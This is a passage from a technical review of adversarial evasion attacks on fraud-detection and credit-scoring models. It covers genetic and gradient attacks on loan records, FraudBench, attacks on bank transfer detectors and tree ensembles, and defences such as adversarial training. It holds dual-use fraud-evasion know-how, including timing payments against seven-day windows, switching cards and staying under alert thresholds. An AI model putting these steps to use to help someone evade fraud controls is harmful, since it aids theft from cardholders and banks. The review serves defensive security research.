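After each step, it also repairs the record to satisfy the rules that have no usable gradient. The rate of valid successes rose from zero to only 9.85%, because fooling the model and satisfying the rules often require different changes to the record.

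Their second attack, MOEVA, uses no gradients. It is a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates breeding and selection:

1. Start with many copies of the original record, which obeys all the rules.
2. Combine pairs of records, taking some fields from each, and randomly alter fields that the attacker controls.
3. Score every new record on the model's risk score, its distance from the original and its total penalty.
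4. Keep the records with the best trade-offs between the three, and repeat.

For 97.48% of the loans, MOEVA produced a valid record that the neural network misclassified. It also works on models that have no gradient. Against a random forest, which averages many decision trees, it succeeded on 41.51% of the loans. With the settings that the group later used, 100 rounds of 100 new records each, the attacker has to query the model for about 10,000 risk scores per loan and also needs the complete list of rules.

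Simonetto and colleagues returned to gradients in 2024 with CAPGD. It adjusts its step size in the same way as the first attack in AutoAttack, starts from both the original record and a random point nearby, and carries some momentum from one step to the next. After every step, it recalculates any field that a formula determines. If a step takes the loan amount to 9,500 and the instalment to 300, this repair sets the instalment to 315.54. Removing the repair clearly weakened the attack on loans, where one network's accuracy under attack was 30.4% without it and 6.3% with it, but not on the other datasets.

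CAA, the Constrained Adaptive Attack, runs CAPGD first and then runs MOEVA on any records that the model still classifies correctly. This order saves time because CAPGD handles the easy cases in seconds. The table gives results for five neural network designs on Lending Club data, with an L2 budget of 0.5. Accuracy is measured only on the loans that the attacker wants to pass off as good.

| Network | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, CAA | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, CAA |
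|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Four of the five networks collapsed even though every altered record obeyed the rules. Adversarial training, the most reliable defence for images, protected two of the five, barely helped a third and ruined the other two. After it, TabNet caught no bad loans. Even the successes may be overstated, because a network that refused more applicants would catch more bad loans with or without an attack, and accuracy on bad loans alone does not measure how many good customers it turned away.

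TabularBench extended these tests to more than 200 models on five datasets, all its developers could find with public data and known relations between fields. Only one of the datasets, Lending Club, is financial. Among normally trained models, resistance to attacks that ignored the rules did not predict resistance to attacks that obeyed them, so a bank that chose its model with an image-style test, which ignores the rules, might choose a vulnerable one.

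The same results suggest that fewer inputs do not make a model safer. Neural networks that detect malicious software from 24,222 inputs kept at least 92% accuracy under CAA, while the loan networks, with 47 inputs, mostly fell below 10%. The number of inputs seems to matter less than which ones the attacker can change and how much the model relies on them.

### FraudBench: one attack under different rules

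FraudBench, published in August 2026, tests directly how much the treatment of rules changes the result. Zeng and colleagues kept the data, model, budget and attack the same and varied only what the attack had to respect. They used four public datasets:

- CCFD is the widely used set of card payments with 0.17% fraud. Its publishers replaced most fields with anonymous mathematical combinations of the originals, so it has no meaningful rules to enforce and serves as a control.
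- IEEE-CIS has 590,540 online payments, of which 3.5% are fraudulent. Its rules cover categories, such as the card type, and amounts and counts that cannot be negative.
- Lending Club has the richest set of relations, including the instalment formula.
- Sparkov has about 1.3 million simulated card payments, of which 0.6% are fraudulent, with rules on categories and ranges.

The researchers mainly attacked a small neural network, using ten steps of CAPGD. No input could change by more than 0.1, measured in standard deviations for numerical fields. They then compared four treatments.

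1. **Unconstrained.** The attack changes anything within the budget, and nobody checks the result.
2. **Filtered afterwards.** The attack runs in the same way, and a checker then discards the invalid records.
3. **Projection.** After each step, the software repairs the record. On Lending Club, it recalculates the instalment from the amount, rate and term. On the two payment datasets, it sets the highest value in each one-hot block to 1 and the rest to 0.
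4. **Projection with a mutability mask.** The mask is a list of ones and zeros, one for each input. Before each step, the software multiplies the proposed changes by the mask, so fields the attacker cannot control stay as they were.

The last treatment can be written as one update:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( Proj_ε( xᵗ + m ⊙ Δᵗ ) )

Δᵗ is the change the attack proposes, m is the mask, and ⊙ multiplies them field by field. Proj_ε brings the record back within the budget, and Π corrects any rules the record breaks. On Lending Club, the mask lets an applicant change fields such as the requested amount, stated income and purpose, but not the credit bureau's records or the platform's own fields.

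Zeng and colleagues counted valid flips, meaning altered records that satisfied every rule and changed the model's answer, and averaged the counts over three runs. They also measured PR-AUC, a score for how well a model finds rare cases, on the attacked data.

| Dataset | Treatment | Valid flips | Share of flips that were valid | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | No attack | – | – | 0.308 |
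| | Unconstrained | 3.7 | 0.1% | 0.105 |
| | Filtered afterwards | 3.7 | 100% | 0.306 |
| | Projection | 2,071.0 | 73.2% | 0.105 |
| | Projection and mask | 2,832.3 | 100% | 0.105 |
| IEEE-CIS | No attack | – | – | 0.433 |
| | Unconstrained | 0 | 0% | 0.075 |
| | Filtered afterwards | 0 | – | 0.433 |
| | Projection | 93.7 | 47.4% | 0.079 |
| | Projection and mask | 4.3 | 100% | 0.412 |
| Sparkov | No attack | – | – | 0.626 |
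| | Unconstrained | 0 | 0% | 0.005 |
| | Filtered afterwards | 0 | – | 0.626 |
| | Projection | 17.0 | 100% | 0.440 |
| | Projection and mask | 13.0 | 100% | 0.501 |

On Lending Club, the attack barely changed the model's PR-AUC (0.306 against 0.308) once invalid loans were filtered out, because it produced few valid ones. An attack that repaired loans as it generated them found hundreds of times as many valid loans. As with masked gradients in image defences, one attack's failure is weak evidence that a model is robust, because a better attack may succeed.

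On the payment datasets, the error is in the opposite direction, and an image-style test would have greatly overstated this attacker's power over Sparkov and IEEE-CIS. Without rules, the attack reduces the Sparkov model's PR-AUC from 0.626 to 0.005, but none of the records behind that figure could exist. With the rules and the mask applied, the PR-AUC is 0.501.

### Why the mask helps on loans and hurts on payments

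Adding the mask, which freezes the lender's fields, increased the number of valid flips on Lending Club from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3, even though it gave the attacker fewer options. The attack remained about as good at changing the model's answer. Dividing the valid flips by the share of flips that were valid, given in the table, puts the total at about 2,830 with projection alone and 2,832 with the mask added. The valid count rose because about a quarter of the earlier flips had broken some rule that the instalment repair did not fix, and freezing the lender's fields prevented those violations.

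The same division for IEEE-CIS gives about 198 flips with projection alone and about four with the mask. The mask almost entirely stopped the attack from changing the model's answer, presumably because the model relied mostly on fields that the mask had frozen. Zeng and colleagues conclude that an attack's success depends on the overlap between the fields an attacker can change and the fields the model uses. This overlap was large on Lending Club and small on IEEE-CIS.

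Whether the IEEE-CIS result is reassuring depends on the mask. Zeng and colleagues call their mask conservative, and a thief may influence some frozen fields indirectly, for instance by making earlier payments that become part of an account's history. A bank would need to draw up its own mask based on what its customers and thieves can do.

The budget also kept the attack on the payment datasets from ever changing a category. In a one-hot block, a limit of 0.1 lets the 1 fall only to 0.9 and a 0 rise only to 0.1, so the repair always restores the original category. A real thief may be able to switch freely to another kind of merchant. The low counts of valid flips on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov are therefore probably too low for an attacker who can choose where to spend the money.

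### How far the FraudBench counts can be trusted

A valid flip is any valid record whose predicted class changes, in either direction. A good loan that the model now refuses counts the same as a bad loan that it now accepts, although only the second helps a fraudster. The published count of 2,832.3 flips does not separate the two kinds. Either could account for most of the flips, since the test set contains roughly 26,800 loans, of which about 5,400 defaulted.

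The undefended network was weak even before any attack, with a PR-AUC of 0.308. A random ranking of the loans would score about 0.20, the share that defaulted. Predictions that are close to guesses may be easier for an attack to change, so a lender with better data might see a smaller effect.

The experiment was also small. To save computing time, the researchers used a random 10% of each dataset, with a fifth of that for testing, and ran each experiment with only three random seeds. On CCFD, this leaves about ten frauds in each test set, which explains why the undefended score under attack varied so much, at 0.598 ± 0.262. They also treated each dataset as a static table and split it at random rather than by date.

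A budget of 0.1 standard deviations allows an equally scaled change in each changeable field, however hard or risky that field is to falsify. If requested loans had a standard deviation of 9,000, for example, the amount could change by 900. Zeng and colleagues describe the budget as a stress test and leave budgets based on the attacker's costs to future work. The budget also doesn't account for verification. If a lender confirms a payslip with the employer, income is much harder to falsify, even if the mask lists it as changeable. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), a study of peer-to-peer loans, acknowledges that its own attacks also leave out much of what lenders do to check an application and of what motivates a borrower to lie.

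The benchmark is also less informative about tree models, which many institutions use, because CAPGD needs a gradient and trees do not have one. Zeng and colleagues used Square Attack instead, without projection or a mask. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network had the best PR-AUC under the unconstrained attack, 0.109 against 0.037 for XGBoost. After filtering, XGBoost was best, with 0.548 against 0.432. A bank choosing by PR-AUC would therefore have picked a different model depending on the test, and neither test involved an attacker who tried to produce valid records.

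### Defences under realistic rules

Zeng and colleagues tested the defences with projection and the mask, except on CCFD, which had no rules to enforce. The table gives PR-AUC under attack.

| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping extreme values | Ensemble of three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
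| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| CCFD | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

Adversarial training was the best defence on all three datasets with rules. On Lending Club it raised the score under attack to 0.316, slightly above the undefended network's score with no attack. On Sparkov the gain was only a little larger than the variation between runs.

Clipping moves any value more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit before the model scores the record. The attack changes each numerical field by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, so most altered values stay well within the limit. Clipping is meant for unusual records, so it does little to stop a competent attacker, who will submit ordinary ones.

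The ensemble averages the fraud probabilities of a logistic regression, XGBoost and the neural network. It did best on CCFD, where the results vary widely, and very badly on the two other payment datasets. Because it is a different model rather than a defence added to the same network, its scores do not show that averaging weakens detectors in general.

Another approach is to add rules. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues added a yes-or-no input for each pair of important fields that the attacker could change. The input is 1 if exactly one of the two fields is above its average, so it jumps between 0 and 1 and has no slope for a search to follow. They assumed that the attacker knew about the new inputs and had to keep them consistent with the fields. MOEVA's success rate on the Lending Club neural network fell from 97.48% to 80.43%, and adding adversarial training lowered it to about 77%. The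 two defences together worked much better on the random forest, where they reduced the success rate from 41.51% to 0.77%.

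## Attacking through account histories, tree models and alert thresholds

Software can make an altered loan application consistent again by recalculating the instalment from the amount, rate and term, because all four are in the same record. A payment record is harder to repair because many of its numbers summarise other payments, most of which the account's owner made. An attack borrowed from image research changes the computed record, but the attacker can submit only a raw transaction, so they must still find a payment that would produce that record.

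### From a record back to a payment

Suppose the holder of the stolen card made six payments in the past week, one on each of six successive days, for 30, 10, 25, 15, 20 and 20 euros (120 euros in total), and then stopped. The thief wants to spend 480 euros. The detector uses three features: the amount of the new payment, and the number and sum of payments over seven days, including the new one. If the thief waits, older payments drop out of the seven-day window, which lowers the number and the sum.

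| Day of the thief's payment | Cardholder's payments in the window | Count | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6, totalling 120 | 7 | 600 |
| 8 | 5, totalling 90 | 6 | 570 |
| 9 | 4, totalling 80 | 5 | 560 |
| 10 | 3, totalling 55 | 4 | 535 |
| 11 | 2, totalling 40 | 3 | 520 |
| 12 | 1, of 20 | 2 | 500 |
| 13 | none | 1 | 480 |

Suppose a gradient attack starts from the day-7 record and changes it to an amount of 480, a count of 3 and a sum of 300. No single payment produces that record. To get a count of 3, the attacker has to pay on day 11, when two payments of 20 euros are still in the window, so a payment of 480 gives a sum of 520. The attack searches a three-dimensional space, but a single payment can reach only seven lines in it, one for each row of the table.

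The thief can also split the money. Four payments of 120 euros on day 7 produce counts of 7, 8, 9 and 10 and sums of 240, 360, 480 and 600, so each payment changes the features of the next. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an attack that raises a card's 24-hour count from 5 to 12. To match that count, someone would have to move several other payments in time, which would change the aggregated features of other records.

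In *Foe for Fraud*, one attack on a card payment record changed each of the fields V1 to V5 by 2.2 and left the amount almost the same. Those fields are mathematical combinations of hidden original fields, so nobody outside the dataset's publisher can tell which payment, if any, would lower V1 from −2.14 to −4.34. A logistic regression misclassified the altered record, but that doesn't show that a thief could submit it.

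### Starting from the payment instead

An attacker can get round the problem by working forwards from transfers to features. In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020), the attacker proposes transfers that a customer could really make, computes the features each one would have, and tests the transfers on a surrogate model.

The researchers had two sets of online transfers from one banking group. The first covers 53,243 customers and 548,833 transactions from January 2012 to August 2013, and the second 58,481 customers and 470,801 transactions from October 2014 to February 2015. Both sets contained only genuine transactions, so the researchers worked with bank staff to create synthetic frauds, which made up about 1% of the total. They modelled these on stolen credentials and hijacked sessions.

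Their attacker has taken over a customer's online banking, for instance with malicious software on the customer's computer, and sends money to an accomplice's account. The recipient is fixed, so the attacker fully controls only the amount and the time. The attacker also needs a month of the victim's past transfers (18 on average, with a median of 11) and some bank's transaction data to train the surrogate. The researchers consider the second requirement the hardest to meet. The attack then runs as follows:

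1. Train a random forest on the transaction data as the surrogate.
2. Choose an amount.
3. List the moments worth trying. For every past transfer and for windows of one hour, one day, seven days and 30 days, these are the moment just after the transfer and the moment just after the window that starts with it has closed.
4. Compute the aggregated features for a transfer at each of those moments and score it with the surrogate.
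5. Send the transfers that the surrogate classifies as genuine.

Step 3 keeps the search small. In the card example, nothing changes until another payment leaves the window, so checking seven moments covers every possibility for that window.

Carminati and colleagues gave the attacker four levels of knowledge. The black-box attacker has the older dataset and does not know which features the detector uses. The second attacker has the detector's training data but does not know its features. The grey-box attacker knows the features but has only the older data. The white-box attacker has an exact copy of the detector.

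They attacked six detectors: a random forest, a neural network, XGBoost, a logistic regression, an active-learning system that learns from analysts' verdicts, and Banksealer, which the bank used. Each detector ranked the transactions by suspicion and raised alerts on the top 1%, about as many as the bank's staff can inspect. The researchers trained the detectors on transactions from October to January, attacked them in February and averaged the results of ten runs with randomly chosen victims.

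The attacker followed one of three plans, each with 1,600 intended frauds: 20 transfers of €2,500 from each of 80 victims, 10 transfers of €10,000 from each of 160, or five transfers of €15,000 from each of 320. Carminati and colleagues say the total at stake is constant, but it is €4 million, €16 million and €24 million respectively, so amounts of money can be compared only within one plan.

The cells below give the evasion rate (the share of submitted frauds that raised no alert), the share of attacks detected, and the money stolen in millions of euros. An attack is all the transfers from one victim. The second column gives the share of ordinary synthetic frauds that each detector missed in validation, before anyone tried to evade it.

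**Twenty transfers of €2,500 per victim**

| Detector | Missed with no attack | Black-box | Black-box with the bank's data | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3.8% | 63%, 93%, 0.65 | 57%, 95%, 0.54 | 65%, 92%, 0.70 | 100%, 0%, 1.58 |
| Neural network | 13.3% | 85%, 44%, 1.59 | 89%, 38%, 1.76 | 88%, 40%, 1.69 | 100%, 0%, 2.53 |
| XGBoost | 6.4% | 80%, 69%, 1.27 | 76%, 74%, 1.11 | 84%, 63%, 1.41 | 100%, 0%, 2.38 |
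| Logistic regression | 53.8% | 100%, 0%, 2.33 | 99%, 1%, 2.36 | 100%, 1%, 2.26 | 100%, 0%, 3.99 |
| Active learning | 10.3% | 54%, 100%, 0.34 | 45%, 97%, 0.41 | 64%, 91%, 0.50 | 100%, 0%, 1.20 |
| Banksealer | 88.5% | 95%, 6%, 2.14 | 94%, 7%, 2.15 | not run | 100%, 0%, 3.89 |

**Five transfers of €15,000 per victim**

| Detector | Black-box | Black-box with the bank's data | Grey-box | White-box |
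|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 62%, 68%, 8.08 | 59%, 66%, 6.33 | 65%, 66%, 8.27 | 100%, 0%, 7.70 |
| Neural network | 88%, 22%, 13.95 | 87%, 24%, 11.65 | 93%, 17%, 14.63 | 100%, 0%, 18.24 |
| XGBoost | 87%, 26%, 13.38 | 83%, 34%, 10.50 | 93%, 20%, 14.06 | 100%, 0%, 17.57 |
| Logistic regression | 98%, 5%, 16.19 | 98%, 4%, 13.78 | 100%, 0%, 16.41 | 100%, 0%, 23.20 |
| Active learning | 84%, 36%, 11.77 | 78%, 45%, 8.65 | 90%, 28%, 11.78 | 100%, 0%, 6.65 |
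| Banksealer | 75%, 26%, 11.67 | 75%, 30%, 9.50 | not run | 100%, 0%, 5.28 |

The abstract by Carminati and colleagues gives evasion rates of 60% to 100%, but the results range from 45% to 100%. Against the active-learning system, the rate was 45% when the attacker had the bank's data and 54% when the attacker did not. Against the random forest, it was 52% in one grey-box test of the middle plan. The abstract's 60% matches the random forest's black-box result in that plan.

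### Missing most frauds and catching most attacks

The random forest missed 63% of the small transfers but still detected 93% of attacks, because one alert is enough to expose an attack. The traffic signs were protected in the same way. The surrogate approved about 58.5% of the planned transfers, or roughly 12 per victim. If each one independently had a 63% chance of passing, all 12 would pass with probability 0.63¹², or about 0.4%. The measured share of undetected attacks was higher, at 7%, presumably because fraud is easier to hide in some customers' histories than in others.

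The random forest seems to have done better than its 63% evasion rate suggests. At €2,500 per transfer, the €650,507 stolen amounts to about 260 successful transfers out of some 936 attempted, or 28%. Carminati and colleagues averaged the evasion rates of individual victims, so a victim with two attempts counts as much as one with 20. That may explain part of the gap, though they do not discuss it.

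Making fewer, larger transfers gave the attacker fewer chances to be caught, and the random forest's detection rate fell to 68%. Carminati and colleagues still judge the attack very risky for a real thief, who would have about a one in three chance of completing it undetected.

Knowing the features or having the bank's data changed most evasion rates by only a few points, and sometimes lowered them. Only an exact copy of the detector raised them much, because it let the attacker discard every transfer that would have triggered an alert. With the large transfers, discarding so many meant that this white-box attacker stole less from the random forest, the active-learning system and Banksealer than the black-box attacker did, so the white-box figure is not an upper limit on losses.

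Results against the weaker detectors make the attack look stronger than it is. Banksealer missed 88.5% of ordinary frauds in validation, so a 95% evasion rate for disguised frauds is only a small increase. The researchers could not tune it and kept the analysts' settings, which mostly treated foreign transactions as suspicious. The random forest is a better test because it missed 3.8% of ordinary frauds and about 60% of disguised ones.

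The figures may err in either direction. Both datasets came from one bank, so the results probably overstate how well a surrogate trained on the older one works. A bank that retrains often on more data might do better than these detectors did. The ordinary frauds were synthetic, so they may have been easier to detect than real ones.

### How many transactions the bank inspects

All of these evasion rates depend on the alert threshold. An attacker's transfer can still look abnormal, as long as it looks less suspicious than the 1% of transfers that trigger alerts.

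*Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System* (Carminati, Polino and colleagues, 2018) had already measured how much the threshold matters for Banksealer. The attacker knew how the system worked and used an optimisation solver to choose the transfer amounts and times that maximised the total stolen. Each transfer's risk score, which Banksealer calculates as the anomaly score times the amount, had to stay below a target. Total spending and the number of transfers each had to be no more than one standard deviation above the customer's average.

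In one test, the attacker aimed for the lower half of the ranking and submitted about 100 frauds. The table gives the share that Banksealer caught.

| Share of transactions inspected | Customers with a long history | Including customers with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 19% | 5% |
| Top 5% | 100% | 30% |
| Top 11% | not needed | 100% |

The bank's analysts could check between 1% and 5% of transactions, depending on staffing, and within that range the same attack could mostly succeed or completely fail. Checking the most suspicious 5% was expensive because only about one alert in 20 was a real fraud. Fraud was hardest to detect among customers with little history, because the system had no clear pattern to compare it with.

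An attacker can also benefit from submitting more frauds than the alert list can hold. When the attacker submitted all of the roughly 10,000 frauds that the solver had generated, 82% of the alerts in the top 1% were correct, but they covered only 4% of the frauds. A thief with enough victims could exploit this, though the bank would also see from a list full of real frauds that something was badly wrong.

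### An insider who can write the record directly

Carminati and colleagues tested an attack by an insider who injects already aggregated records into the bank's system, and so doesn't have to find a payment that matches them. They trained a neural network on the older dataset, altered fraud records with three gradient attacks, and then tried the altered records on a random forest trained on the same data and features.

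| Attack | Fooled the neural network | Fooled the random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient method | 99.3% | 16.1% |
| Saliency map, which changes the most influential fields | 98.2% | 16.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 12% | 9.3% |

The first two attacks fooled the network almost every time, though with large changes to some fields, and they rarely carried over to the forest. The Carlini-Wagner result is odd because that attack succeeded on every image in its original tests. Poor settings for this data may explain it.

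The insider had more freedom than the outsider with a month of history, but did much worse against a random forest. This is likely because the insider practised on a neural network as a surrogate, while the outsider practised on a random forest. The comparison is rough, since the two tests targeted different forests.

Biarese's master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, *AdvBench*, supports that explanation. He adapted gradient attacks and decision-based attacks, which need only a model's decisions, to change only the amount and time of a transfer. He ran them on the attacker's own surrogate, with no test queries to the bank, and simulated eight weeks of fraud against detectors that were retrained every two weeks. The decision-based attacks could use an XGBoost surrogate, but the gradient attacks needed a neural network. The neural network wrongly flagged genuine transfers more than 13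 times as often, so the attacker discarded many transfers that would have worked.

Against an XGBoost detector whose features the attacker didn't know, the single-step gradient attack FGSM stole €49,552 under the most cautious strategy, and the best decision-based attack stole €2.29 million. Nearly all the transfers that the gradient attacks did submit got past the detector. When the detector was a neural network whose features the attacker knew, the gradient-based saliency-map attack stole €338,797, about twice as much as the best decision-based attack.

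### Why gradients fail on trees

Random forests and boosted trees such as XGBoost and LightGBM have no useful gradient to follow. Each tree sorts a record by comparing fields with fixed thresholds until it reaches a leaf, and the leaf holds a number. A boosted model adds up the numbers from all its trees. For the stolen card, imagine a model with three tiny trees:

- If the seven-day sum is under 500 euros, add −1; otherwise add +1.
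- If the amount is under 300 euros, add −0.5; otherwise add +0.5.
- If the seven-day count is under 4, add −0.2; otherwise add +0.8.

A total above zero raises an alert. The payment of 480 euros on day 7 scores 1 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 2.3, and a payment of 479 or 470 euros scores the same. The score changes only at thresholds, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and PGD, the multi-step image attack, has no direction to move in.

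Attackers can still evade a model whose slope is zero, as image research on masked gradients showed. The three trees have only eight combinations of leaves, and anyone who has the model can list them. The trees' total falls below zero only if the sum is under 500 and either the amount is under 300 or the count is under 4. So a thief who pays on day 7 can spend just under 300 euros. Waiting until day 11 raises the limit to just under 460, and on day 13 the full 480 passes. But waiting also gives the cardholder more time to block the card, and the thief has to know the card's history to work out these limits.

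### Searching a tree model exactly

A real model has hundreds of trees and far too many combinations to list. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, turned the search into a mixed-integer linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program has four parts:

- A variable for each threshold comparison, equal to 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Constraints keep them consistent, because an amount under 300 is also under 500.
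- A variable for each leaf. Exactly one leaf in each tree is active, and it must agree with the comparisons on the path to it.
- A constraint that the active leaves add up to the answer the attacker wants.
- An objective that minimises the distance from the original record.

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that finding a record that evades a tree ensemble is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every model. However, they report acceptable running times for all common models. On handwritten digits, boosted trees and random forests could be evaded with smaller changes than any other type of model they compared, including a neural network and a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed adversarial examples on models being too linear, but that explanation does not fit tree models, which are highly nonlinear.

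The program can also include rules about which records may exist, as long as the rules are linear. "The sum equals 120 plus the amount" is such a rule, so an attacker who knows the history could in principle search directly for a valid payment, without having to find one that matches a chosen set of feature values.

If an exact solver finds no solution, no adversarial example exists within the limits, as *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) explains. Gradient attacks cannot give the defender this guarantee. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) describes a quicker alternative to exact search called Veritas. It searches a graph in which each point is a leaf, and leaves from different trees are linked when one record could reach both.

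Retraining on altered records can protect a tree model, but only against the kinds of changes it was trained on. Kantchelian and colleagues generated more than 11 million altered digits during training and made a boosted model much harder to evade without losing accuracy. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles* cites evidence that the same kind of training, when aimed at attacks that change a few fields, left a model weaker against attacks that make smaller changes to many fields.

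### Attacking trees with queries

The exact methods need the complete set of trees. An attacker without them can run the search on a surrogate model or query the target, but query attacks vary widely in how well they work. ZOO estimates a gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring the change in score, which is usually zero for a tree model.

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, compared query attacks on models that detect phishing sites and network intrusions. They averaged each model's accuracy over perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations. On the phishing data, XGBoost averaged 0.98 under ZOO, the same as with no attack, and 0.36 under Square Attack, a random search that used only 150 queries per record. Giving ZOO ten times as many steps did not change its result. ZOO was slightly more effective against a random forest, whose averaged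 trees produce a smoother score.

A bank that tested XGBoost with ZOO alone could easily conclude that the model was robust. But the Square Attack figure probably overstates the danger, because the 48 phishing features take only two or three values each, and a shift of 0.3 standard deviations would usually give a value that no website can have. ZOO also doesn't always fail against XGBoost, since it succeeded every time against Cartella and colleagues' loan model once they had corrected the threshold.

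Insurance models have the same weakness. *An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection* (2025) reports that gradient attacks were hard to apply to XGBoost, but random noise degraded its performance more than that of a neural network that processes sequences. A generative network trained to produce claims that a model accepts fooled both models 99% of the time.

### Training on attacks that pass through the features

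Adversarial training for a payment model has the same inversion problem as an attack, because altered feature values may not match any possible set of transactions. Training on such impossible records teaches the model to resist attacks that nobody can make. Melo and colleagues, most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, avoided this by altering raw transactions and updating the aggregated features to match.

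Some features are easy to update exactly. If a card's hourly sum is 1,200 and the current payment falls from 100 to 50, the new sum is 1,150. Moving a payment in time is harder because it changes which other payments are in the window, and recalculating every window during training would be slow. For busy groups, such as all payments to one large shop, the researchers used a table of average values by time. For small groups, such as payments with one card, they trained separate models to predict how each feature would change with the delay. They discarded the features that these models predicted badly, which did not significantly weaken the detector.

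They also replaced the image researchers' single budget with a price list, based on interviews with fraud experts:

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time, by up to a week | up to 18 |
| Amount, from 2% to five times the original | up to 26 |
| New card number, other card details unchanged | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

Changing everything costs 100. The prices are illustrative, but they allow for switching cards, which an attack on one account's history does not. A new card resets the history, so its count goes back to 1, and the thief no longer has to shape a payment to fit someone else's habits. Changing cards was among the most effective moves in the tests. Aggregated features protect a bank much less against a thief with many cards than against a thief with one.

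The experiment used about 34 million online card payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent, with 250 features designed for a production system. The detector was a LightGBM model that caught 58% of frauds while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine payments. Trying 500 random combinations of changes for each fraud got past the detector 20% to 80% of the time, depending on how much the attacker could spend. A greedy search, which at each step tests every possible change and keeps the best one, usually did better.

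Melo and colleagues then attacked 5% of the frauds in the training set, updated the model on the altered frauds and repeated the process until performance stopped improving. They measured how well each model separated fraud from genuine payments at low false-alarm rates. Moderate attacks cut the ordinary model's score by about 30%, and the strongest attacks reduced it to the level of random guessing. The hardened models avoided most of that loss but scored 4% to 7% lower on ordinary payments.

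This is better evidence than most image-style tests on financial data, because every attack began with something a thief could do. The test still favors the attacker, since the search had access to the model's score after each trial, which a shop's checkout never shows. It may also favor the defense, because the researchers tested the hardened models with the kinds of change they had trained on. They suggest testing next on data from a period when real fraudsters changed their methods.

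### Neural models that read the payments themselves

Since 2025, several payment companies have published neural networks that process an account's past payments one by one, instead of relying on hand-made sums and counts as older models did. The new networks might bring back two conditions of the image attacks, a usable gradient and a direct path from the attacker's changes to the model's input.

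*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that Ant International put into service in June 2026. It has about 7 billion parameters and combines three inputs. The first is the sequence of past payments by the user, the card and the device, with each payment's amount, categories and elapsed time. The second is a row of ordinary transaction fields and engineered features. The third is a numerical summary of the user's links to other users.

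A neural network of this kind has a gradient, so anyone with its parameters could compute how a change in the new payment's amount would alter the score, without inverting a seven-day sum. That restores part of the image setting, but the attacker still controls little of the input:

- A thief can add payments to a history but cannot edit earlier ones. At a global online marketplace the average history had 29.5 payments, and across a mixed group of merchants it had 7.8, so a single new payment probably carries more weight in the mixed group.
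- The engineered features are still there, with their old inversion problem.
- The system computes the summary of user links offline and looks it up when a payment arrives, so nothing in the payment can change it at that moment.
- Ant has not published the detailed architecture or training settings, and it trained the model mainly on its own payments, which makes a good surrogate hard to build.

The sequence matters most to the model's accuracy. On a sample of Ant's payments, average precision, a measure close to PR-AUC, was 3.89% with all three inputs. It fell to 1.06% without the sequences, 2.49% without the transaction fields and 2.94% without the user links. An attacker who could shape the sequence would therefore be changing the most influential input. Fraudsters already try this through what Han and colleagues call account nurturing, in which they patiently build up routine-looking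 activity before the misuse begins, without needing to compute gradients.

In a live test, three models scored real payments for eight weeks without blocking any. The new model's top 0.5% of scores contained 29.8% of the payments that turned out to be risky, compared with 7.4% for a regularly retrained XGBoost tree model and 16.5% for an older neural network. When the models then made real decisions, the rate of charges reversed after customer complaints was 28% lower with the new model than with XGBoost.

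Even so, about 70% of the risky payments fell outside the top 0.5% with no adversarial attack on the model, so many thieves may get through a live platform without needing one. On a public set of synthetic card payments, the same design caught 83% of frauds at the same threshold. The data differ in many ways, but a gap that large is a reason to doubt laboratory detectors that catch nearly all ordinary fraud, such as Carminati and colleagues' random forest, which caught 96%.

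A model that reads sequences can also pick up patterns that look like an attacker's trial and error. Han and colleagues examined a cluster of 374 histories, dominated by a type that includes both attempts to get past the controls and genuine histories that resemble them. After a rejection, 95.6% of the next attempts in the cluster were at the same merchant, compared with 70.7% outside it, and the median gap was 4.8 minutes, compared with 22.8 hours. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) describes one such history, in which the first rejection was followed by an attempt with a new card on the same device and IP address. After the second rejection, the card and device changed but the address did not. This third attempt went through, two minutes after the first.

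## Learning about a detector when every test is a real transaction

A thief who tries another card after a rejection is running a crude version of the query attacks that image researchers use. An image attacker can practice on hundreds or thousands of versions of a picture before the real attack, but a card fraudster can't. Lunghi and colleagues explain in their paper on FRAUD-RLA that the detector judges every transaction the fraudster submits, so each test is also an attack. The thief may lose the use of a card if the test is rejected, and has committed a successful fraud if it is accepted.

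### What a thief learns from one test

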